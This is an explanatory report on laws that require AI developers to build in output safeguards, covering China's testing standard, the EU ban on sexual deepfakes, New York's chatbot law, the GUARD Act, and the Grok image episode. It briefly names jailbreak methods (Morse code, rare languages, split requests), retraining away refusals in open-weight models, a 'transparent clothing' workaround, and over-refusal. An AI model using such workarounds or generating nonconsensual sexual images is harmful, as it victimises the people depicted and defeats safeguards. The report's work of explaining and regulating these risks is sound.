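# Government mandates for built-in safety constraints on AI outputs, enforced by sanctions

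## Output constraints and sanctions explained

An output constraint is a limit that a developer builds into an AI model, or into the service around it, to prevent certain outputs. Most chatbot companies already set such limits by choice, so their chatbots refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous virus or to write sexual scenes about children. Some governments now have output mandates, which are laws that require such limits and impose penalties, or sanctions, on companies that lack them. New York signed one in October 2026 for chatbots that talk to minors. In July 2026, the European Union adopted a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

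Most of these products run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text. Many also make images. Language models compose each answer afresh, so a developer cannot simply delete the bad ones in advance. Developers have to limit outputs through several safeguards, meaning technical or organisational measures that each catch some of the bad outputs.

### The path of a request

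Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a neighbour to an image-making chatbot and asks for a version without clothes. Developers begin guarding against such requests when they choose the training data. Image generators that learned from pictures of nudity are well suited to making fake intimate images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, so a developer can remove such pictures. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, bars a company from collecting data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". Filtering is imprecise, however, because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and the same picture may be abusive in one setting and medical in another.

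The developer then trains the model to refuse. Human raters score sample answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The developer also trains the model against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak may put the request in Morse code, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or split it into parts that look harmless on their own.

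A user's request often passes through an input filter before it reaches the model. The crudest filter is a list of forbidden words. The Chinese standard recommends at least 10,000 of them, with weekly updates. A classifier, which is a separate model that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and forbidden, makes finer distinctions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a further check that compares uploaded pictures with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material.

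Classifiers have most trouble when harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic share a vocabulary. A question about self-harm, for example, may come from someone in danger or from a nurse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a publicly downloadable input classifier, addresses this by specifying, for each subject, the conduct to block and the contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) similarly uses plain-language rules to define permitted and restricted content, and trains the classifier on labelled examples that follow those rules. Without the rules for permitted content, the classifier produces more false refusals, meaning refusals of lawful and harmless requests.

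If the filter lets the request through, the model may still refuse. Short of refusal, Anthropic can steer the answer when a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, by adding instructions to the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words.

An output classifier examines what the model produces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a two-stage classifier for biological, chemical and cybersecurity content. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If it does, a second model matches the answer to a category in a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also tracks patterns inside the model while it generates text. If they suggest that harmful output is coming, the text pauses on the user's screen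 until another check clears or blocks it.

Finally, developers monitor accounts across multiple exchanges. Anthropic summarizes conversations to find misuse that shows only in aggregate, and it can warn users or close their accounts. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and a narrower range from vetted security researchers and laboratories. The same prompt can therefore get different answers depending on who sends it, which complicates any law that treats an output as simply allowed or forbidden.

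Engineers call this layering defence-in-depth. A harmful request has to get past every layer, so one weak filter need not defeat the whole system, although attackers still often get through. A recital (an explanatory paragraph) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on sexual images to the EU's AI Act, lists a similar sequence of possible safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, filtering, usage restrictions and abuse detection.

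### Who controls which step

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an earlier version of the chatbot bill that the governor signed in October, distinguishes three parties. The developer creates the model, the operator makes a service available to the public, and the user types the request. EU law instead distinguishes providers, who place a system on the market or put it into service, from deployers, who use it.

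The developer and operator are often the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. But many operators rent access to another company's model and put their own name on the product. These operators have information that the developer lacks. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, a help page for such operators, suggests requiring customers to sign up, giving each user an identifier, and warning or suspending repeat offenders. Passing the identifiers to Anthropic is optional. If an operator withholds them, the developer will find it harder to trace a series of bad requests to one person.

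Making a model open-weight changes the situation more than any contract does. Anyone can then download, run and alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

| Step | Hosted service | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Developer | Developer, before release only |
| Refusal training | Developer | Developer, before release; others can undo it |
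| Input filter | Developer, operator or both | Whoever runs the model |
| Output classifier | Developer, operator or both | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring of accounts | Operator sees users; developer sees the operator | Whoever runs a service; nobody on a private computer |

The developer of an open-weight model controls only the two steps before release, and one of those is fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a person with the weights can train away the refusals or remove the code meant to prevent harmful use. The developer cannot recall copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Whoever runs the model can choose whether to add a filter like HaloGuard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found little about safeguards in developers' own documentation, and almost nothing on whether those safeguards survive tampering.

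The EU text partly allows for this. Its test is whether a system yields the forbidden material "without requiring significant technical modification", and its recital says corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system. The text does not specify how much retraining counts as significant.

### Three forms of legal duty

Mandates differ in what a company has to do wrong before it is in breach.

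Under a **duty of result**, the company breaks the law whenever the forbidden output appears, however careful it was. The New York State Assembly's print comes close to imposing this duty. It would bar operators from giving minors a chatbot with features that "generate outputs" suggesting it is human, with no exception for operators who tried hard to prevent such outputs. But because the print uses the term "design features", an operator could argue that one stray answer is not a feature. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the signed law still defines its twelve prohibited categories as design features.

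Under a **duty of reasonable safeguards**, the company is in breach only if its safeguards were inadequate. The European Union applies this test to general-purpose image generators. If sexual images of real people are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" measures against them. Measures are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably effective, so the standard rises as the technology improves. If a product's purpose is to make such images, the ban applies outright, whatever safeguards the provider has.

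A **pass mark** is a score that a model must reach on a set of test questions. The Chinese standard requires that at least 90 percent of sampled outputs contain none of 31 listed risks. It also includes a test of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse.

The practical difference is large. A model that gives one forbidden answer in every thousand test questions would easily pass the Chinese test, since even 100 would be a pass. In Europe, the result would depend on what other developers achieve and on how the company responded to reports of misuse. Under a strict duty of result, the single forbidden answer would be a violation.

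### The kinds of sanction

A fine per violation is the most common sanction in the American states. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000 under New York's new law. The total a company could owe depends on what counts as a violation, which the Assembly's print of the bill did not define. If every forbidden answer counted separately, a thousand answers could cost $25 million. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that an earlier New York law on AI companions instead sets a penalty of up to $15,000 per day.

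A fine tied to turnover is a percentage of a company's annual sales, so it grows with the company. The EU's AI Act uses fines of this kind.

Courts can also order a company to stop. The Assembly's print would let the attorney general go to court when a company "is about to engage in" unlawful conduct, before any harm has occurred, and would let judges take away the profits. Removing a product from the market goes further, because the company loses the product, not just some revenue. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties, along with damages and the destruction of data. In the Assembly's print, destruction would cover unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". A company could therefore lose a model that took months to train if it obtained the data unlawfully, but not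 for a bad output alone.

Criminal penalties are rare. In *Common Chatbot Provisions*, a survey of American bills, Gluck and Fryc (2026) found a few that would make chatbot behaviour a crime, including a Tennessee bill that would create a Class A felony. EU countries may impose penalties of a criminal nature for breaching the ban on sexual images, provided they do not punish the same conduct twice.

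Many of the bills in that survey would also let injured people sue. These lawsuits can cost a company more than a fine, but they are not sanctions in the sense used here, because the state does not impose them.

### Neighbouring rules

Several kinds of law resemble output mandates and often appear in the same statute. The most common are disclosure rules. New York's earlier companion law requires operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI, both at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours in long sessions, and the EU requires companies to mark AI-generated content. These rules don't restrict what an AI can produce, so a correctly labelled fake nude satisfies a labelling rule but still breaks the EU's ban.

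California's law of September 2026 sets procedures for chatbot developers, who must assess the risks to children each year, publish the results and submit to an independent audit, Xinhua reports. Age assurance, which means any method of establishing whether a user is an adult or a minor, is a separate requirement, but a mandate that protects only minors depends on it. New York's law requires companies to offer an age assurance method that does not rely on government identification, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

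Other laws punish the user, so the person who had the neighbour's photograph altered may have committed a crime whatever the chatbot's developer did. The EU regulation covers both developers and users but sets different rules for them. It forbids a deployer to use a system to make such images, but does not ban generating them by accident. A mandate on the developer applies before an image is made and does not depend on the police finding the person who typed the request.

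### Three positions

Supporters of mandates with penalties argue that companies will reliably protect people only if they are penalized for failing to. New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the chatbot bill with the attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* cites the "tragic outcomes" of companion chatbots as the reason for the bill.

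Those who oppose these mandates on free-expression grounds argue that a chatbot's outputs are speech, and that a list of forbidden outputs is a list of things the government does not want said. The European Union concedes that its ban interferes with freedom of expression but defends the interference as justified and closely tailored.

A third camp shares the worry about harm but prefers another instrument: liability after an injury, independent audits, or testing before release.

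They disagree on four points. The first is whether the safeguards hold, both against people who try to break them and in models that anyone can alter. The second is whether regulators can detect violations and impose penalties that matter to large or foreign companies. The third is how much mandates hinder innovation and who bears the burden. The fourth is whether mandates stay limited to the abuse that prompted them or spread to lawful speech. For example, the 31 risks in the Chinese standard include pornography and incitement to terrorism, but also "harming the national image".

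## Laws and bills that require built-in constraints

China, the European Union and New York have adopted output mandates. China tests a model before the public may use it. The EU bans image generators that lack adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. New York restricts what a chatbot may tell users unless the operator has established that they are adults. The GUARD Act, a federal bill before the US Senate, would keep minors off companion chatbots altogether.

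### China: a test before release

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, as did DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which sell models of the kind it covers.

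The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include terrorism, pornography and political offences such as inciting subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and the use of someone's likeness. The last two are grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers, and they apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine, finance and psychological counselling.

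To test a model against this list, a company assembles three banks of questions, which it must update at least monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks and every language and medium that the service supports. A second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third bank must include questions on Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health, subjects that a cautious developer might otherwise block entirely. Testers then draw random samples from the banks and score the model's responses.

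| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Outputs free of the 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 15 refused |

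A model has to meet all four thresholds. The last one matters because a model that refused everything would do well on the other three. But only the 90 percent figure appears in the main body of the standard. The sample sizes and refusal thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference", which recommends a way of testing.

Allowing 100 bad answers in 1,000 is stricter than it looks, because the questions target the listed risks and a model that fails a tenth of them would fail much less often in ordinary use. The score also applies to the model's raw output, so a developer cannot pass by putting a strong output filter on a badly trained model. However, the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, so a good score may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

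The standard also regulates what happens before and after the test. At least 96 percent of the training data sampled must be clean when people check at least 4,000 items, and at least 98 percent when software checks a tenth of the data. Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must repeat its safety assessment after any important update to the model. If the model runs on a phone or another device, the company must install a module that screens outputs against a keyword list, keeps logs, and updates itself when the device is online.

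### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. Its force comes from a separate regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures require services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials apply this description broadly, to most chatbots open to the public.

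The company sends its provincial internet office a safety self-assessment report, its keyword list and its test questions. Officials try out the model before the national regulator decides. According to its introduction, GB/T 45654-2025 supports this filing process, so it is the obvious benchmark for both companies and officials. A company that disregards the standard risks being unable to offer its product lawfully to the public.

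A company whose model gets a low score has to retrain it and apply again, which takes time, but the company is not fined for the score. Sanctions apply to breaches of the Interim Measures themselves. Regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also impose fines under other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law. They can have services from abroad blocked.

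A company that passes the test is still barred from producing any forbidden content, because the Interim Measures make no allowance for the tenth of answers that the test tolerates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, take corrective steps such as retraining the model, and report the matter. Providers in China must therefore reach a pass mark to enter the market and then meet something close to a duty of result, although regulators usually respond to a bad answer first by ordering the provider to fix it.

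### The European Union: a ban with two branches

Regulation 2026/1744 added two prohibited practices to the AI Act, and both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text. The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Minnesota's HF 1606 also targets "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs.

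Almost any capable image generator could produce such material if its developer took no precautions. Banning every system that could do so would remove most image generators from the market, so the regulation limits the provider's liability to two situations.

The first branch covers systems whose **intended purpose** is to make the forbidden material, such as an app that advertises that it can undress anyone. A company may still offer a tool for making intimate images of consenting adults, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, according to recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

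The second branch applies to general-purpose systems, for which making such images is a possible use but not the goal. The provider is in breach only if all of the following hold:

- The forbidden material is a **reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome** of the system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions. One freak image that nobody can produce again would probably not be enough.
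- A user can obtain it without significant technical modification. Rewording a prompt would not count as such a modification.
- The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

Besides data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, recital 12 suggests safe prompt design, output controls, guardrails that check prompts as the system runs, and a procedure for reporting material and acting on the reports. A provider does not need all of these. For example, someone who has released a downloadable model cannot be expected to follow up reports of misuse the way a company that runs its own website can. The measures must be state of the art and withstand jailbreaks that the provider could have foreseen.

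It is less clear how well the safeguards have to work. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recital also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Recitals are not binding, though courts use them to interpret the articles. A provider whose filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts would have a good argument under the recital but a weaker one under the article, particularly if users make millions of attempts.

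### What the EU ban leaves out

For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person. It does not cover cartoons, nudes that resemble nobody in particular, or realistic pictures in which clothing covers the intimate parts. Changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture is also allowed, provided the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. The recital mentions virtual clothes-fitting and medical imaging among the uses that can remain lawful.

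The rule for child sexual abuse material has no consent exception, but it exempts conduct that national law treats as legitimate, such as police work. Recital 13 extends this exemption to testers who try to make a system produce such material in order to assess its compliance. Otherwise, a developer who tested the safeguard directly would risk committing an offence.

The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from its bans on prohibited practices. Someone who releases an open-weight image generator with a ready-made interface therefore needs adequate safeguards at the time of release. It is less clear whether this applies to someone who publishes only the weights, because the ban covers AI "systems", which the Act distinguishes from the models inside them. A publisher could argue that bare weights are not yet a system.

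The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. The ban would therefore cover a photographer who makes fake nudes of clients for business purposes, but not a man who makes one from a neighbour's picture at home, although he may be committing a crime under national law.

### EU fines and guidelines

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, press release, 2 December), whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage therefore sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000.

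The Commission's AI Office supervises systems embedded in very large online platforms and systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, built the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used another law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services.

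The Commission published draft guidelines on the same day and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before they know the Commission's final view of what the ban requires, including what makes a safeguard "adequate".

### EU duties for the most capable models

The AI Act sets broader duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose failures could affect public health, security or society across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

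Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security failures. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, lists four risks they should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

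These duties are a looser form of output mandate because the Act does not list forbidden answers. A company worried about biological weapons could train its model to refuse dangerous requests, put a classifier on the outputs, or give access only to vetted laboratories. If its mitigation is inadequate, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

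### New York: twelve forbidden features

New York's governor signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It specifies the chatbot behaviour it forbids, whereas California's SB 1119 relies on risk assessments and audits. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. The examples on the right are illustrations, not part of the law.

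| Forbidden feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has emotions | Playing a detective who is afraid of the dark |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | Describing itself as the user's tutor |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when asked | Naming its favourite band |
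| Flattery or sycophancy | Calling a weak essay brilliant |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Asking about loneliness during algebra homework |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Asking how last week's exam went |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Describing what it dreamed about |
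| Any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general adds by regulation | Depends on the regulations |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Writing a starvation diet |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Telling a child to hide the chats from a parent |
| Putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | Prolonging a dangerous role-play to keep the user online |
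| Producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Writing a graphic sex scene |

The entries vary greatly in how easy they are to apply. Developers can train a classifier to recognise a graphic sex scene, and they can turn off long-term memory. Flattery is much harder to define, since a teacher might say "good question" to any pupil. According to Levy, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, said several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

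The law's title refers to AI companions, but its definition covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. General-purpose chatbots fall under it even if nobody markets them as friends. Three groups of products are exempt:

- customer-service chatbots that cannot discuss anything else;
- research, technical and efficiency tools that cannot discuss topics outside their specified purpose;
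- systems that businesses use internally.

A program that can answer only mathematical questions would therefore have a good claim to the second exemption, but a general chatbot that a student uses for mathematics would not.

### New York's default for users of unknown age

An operator may provide the forbidden features only if it does not actually know that the user is a minor and has used an approved age assurance method to determine that the user is not one. Without the age assurance requirement, an operator could avoid the law by never asking whether a user is a minor.

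As a result, everyone starts with the restricted version. A 50-year-old who declines the age check must get the same chatbot as a 12-year-old. The law is strict about outputs but more forgiving about honest mistakes of age. If an operator properly checks a 15-year-old's age and wrongly concludes that the user is an adult, it can provide the full version until it learns the truth.

Operators can use the age assurance methods approved under New York's earlier law on addictive social media feeds. Where the attorney general's rules are not yet in force, S9051B sets its own minimum requirements. An operator must offer more than one method and guard against circumvention. It may rely on a user's statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must delete the information it collects immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep the data.

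S9051B keeps the court orders and other remedies of the earlier version of the bill. It does not define how to count violations, each of which can cost up to $25,000. If a chatbot flatters the same child 40 times, a court could count one violation for the feature, one for the relationship with the user, or 40 for the separate outputs, so the maximum could be $25,000 or $1 million. The phrase "design features" favours the lower count, but the state could argue for the higher one because the definition refers to "any point" in an interaction.

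The law also makes it harder for a company to avoid liability through its contracts or corporate structure. It voids any clause in which users waive their protection. A court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the group deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering what it is owed.

### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, would impose age checks and output constraints across the United States. The committee version, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), contains three kinds of rules.

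The most far-reaching bill would prohibit minors from using **AI companions**. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meet at least one of two further conditions. The first is that the chatbot shows attachment to the user or responds to the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a persistent persona and presents itself as a character or a sentient or social being. Some general-purpose chatbots might meet this definition because people often confide in them.

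Companies would have to require every user of an AI companion to have an account, and freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect. Users could restore their accounts by proving they were adults, for instance with an identity document or through a bank account that the bank had verified. Entering a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would also have to repeat the check periodically.

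A second set of rules would apply to nearly all chatbots and to users of every age. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The company would have to program it not to claim to be human when asked. The chatbot also could not represent itself as a licensed professional. The last two requirements are output constraints, and the rule on professional status is worded as a duty of result.

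The third set would create new **criminal offences**. A company could not make a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes such conduct to them erotically, or makes certain sexual images available to them. The same standard would apply to a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide, self-harm, imminent violence or homicide. Because these offences require knowledge or recklessness, a developer whose safeguards failed unexpectedly would have a defence. That defence would be hard to make if the developer had received a hundred credible reports and left the product unchanged.

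Each criminal offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000, with no prison term. Breaches of the rules on age checks, disclosures and access by minors would carry civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, ten times New York's maximum, but the bill is no clearer than New York's rules about what counts as one violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a breach but could not collect the federal penalties.

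The GUARD Act would preserve state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. It is unclear whether New York's law would pass this test. New York lets minors keep using a chatbot if the operator removes the forbidden features, whereas the bill would bar minors from AI companions completely. But New York also restricts flattery, opinions and memory in chatbots that the bill might not classify as companions.

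The Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) approved the bill by 22 votes to none on 30 April. It went to the full Senate on 11 May and joined the calendar of bills awaiting floor action, the latest step listed by the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*. A House bill of the same name went to two committees on 30 April, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*. The Senate version would take effect 180 days after enactment.

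### One chatbot under three laws

A hypothetical company with worldwide sales of €2 billion a year wants to offer the same chatbot in Shanghai, Berlin and New York in January 2027. The chatbot answers questions on any subject and edits photographs. It remembers earlier conversations, asks returning users about their lives and plays fictional characters. New users type in their date of birth, and the company does not check it.

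The company has trained the chatbot to refuse to undress people in photographs, but for two months users have gotten around this by asking it to make clothing transparent. Several victims have complained, and the company has done nothing.

Before applying in China, the company runs the recommended tests. People find 60 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, and software finds 70 in another. The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, but also 24 of the 300 it should answer.

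| Aspect of the chatbot | China | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to 6–7% of risky questions | Complies: the limit is 10% | Outside the ban, unless they are forbidden images | May breach if the answers fall under the twelve features and the user's age is unverified |
| Refusal of 8% of harmless questions | Fails: the recommended limit is 5% | No rule in the ban | No rule |
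| Transparent-clothing trick | Can pass the test, but illegal images in use require correction | Breach: foreseeable, reproducible and left uncorrected | Breach if the image is sexually explicit and the user's age is unverified |
| Memory, personal questions and fictional characters | Not among the 31 risks as such | Outside the ban | Breach for users of unverified age |
| Unchecked date of birth | Must keep minors out if the service is unsuitable for them | No age check in the ban | Does not establish that a user is an adult |

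In China, the company's main problem is that its model is too cautious. It has to retrain the model to answer at least nine more of the 300 harmless questions without answering too many that it should refuse. It cannot lawfully offer the chatbot to the public until it completes the filing process, even if the remaining problem is small.

The company's position in the EU is worse. Its purpose is lawful and it has some safeguards, so the first branch of the ban does not apply. But a user can repeat the trick with an ordinary prompt, and the company has ignored complaints for two months. It would struggle to show that its measures were adequate or that it corrected reported misuse. The maximum fine is 7 percent of €2 billion, or €140 million. If the company had blocked the trick within days and could show that its filters matched the best available, the first few images might not have put it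 in breach.

In New York, a company could meet most of the requirements by giving everyone who has not passed an age check a restricted version without memory, characters or personal questions, and keeping the full version for verified adults. It would still have to deal with flattery and opinions, which are harder to switch off because they come from the model's general manner of answering.

These fixes can interfere with one another. A stricter image filter might help in Berlin but also block harmless pictures about health, adding to the false refusals that count against the company in the Chinese test. The company could use different filters in each market, but it would then have to maintain and test several versions of its product.

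The laws also protect different people. S9051B protects young users from what a chatbot shows them, so it does not make the company liable if a verified adult in New York uses the transparent-clothing trick on a photograph of a neighbour. The EU ban protects the neighbour, so the user's age makes no difference.

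## The case for mandates backed by penalties

Supporters of output mandates argue first that people cannot always protect themselves from harm by chatbots. Avoiding a chatbot does not protect someone if a stranger uses it to undress them in a photograph. Children choose to use chatbots, but supporters argue that they are too young to judge the risk and that parents often do not know what chatbots tell their children. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. LaCasse reports that Hochul said he had hidden his intentions from his parents, "but he had spoken to a chatbot about it."

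Common Sense Media, which helped write the bill, said technology companies were using children as "guinea pigs" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Its chief executive, James Steyer, called selling dangerous chatbot features to children "reckless endangerment" (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026). Attorney General Letitia James spoke of "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose too many children to dangerous content (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*).

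Many children use chatbots for companionship or advice. In a Common Sense Media survey, 72 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. The research organisation RAND found in June 2026 that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a Common Sense Media fact sheet for legislators, describes how a child starts using a general-purpose chatbot for homework, moves on to personal matters, and comes to treat its answers as advice from a trusted friend.

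These surveys measure use rather than harm. As evidence of harm, supporters rely mainly on individual deaths and on Common Sense Media's own tests, in which chatbots readily produced explicit sexual content and dangerous advice.

The argument from consent is strongest for people who never used the product, such as the woman in the photograph, and weakest for adults who know what they are using. New York's law lets adults use the full version once they pass an age check.

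### The Grok episode

Supporters' best evidence that voluntary safeguards can fail comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On the social network X, which xAI also owns, users could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress real women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The targets included actresses, influencers and ordinary users. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself.

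In the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) traced the surge in Grok's image output to 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The *Times* reporters used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, analysed a random sample with AI assistance. The third estimate comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

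| Group | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The *Times* figure implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center applied its own share to 4.6 million images from a slightly longer period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The shares differ partly because the groups counted different things. AI Forensics found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so about 43 percent of all images showed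 women in minimal attire, which is close to the *Times* figure.

The number for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which overstates the evidence. The Center's definition includes swimwear, so some of the images may not legally be abuse material. For the same reason, many of the pictures of adults would fall outside the EU's new ban, which does not apply where clothing covers the intimate parts.

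X tightened its rules amid a public outcry and investigations by several governments. On 8 January it limited image-making on X to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rules did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private when Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January.

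The company was able to restrict the feature within two weeks, at least in public, so it is hard to argue that no safeguard was available. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". She cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

Grok, however, was only one company's product, and its failure does not show that voluntary safeguards fail everywhere. Supporters can still argue for a mandate because companies that already have good safeguards would lose little under it, and the sanctions are meant for companies that lack them.

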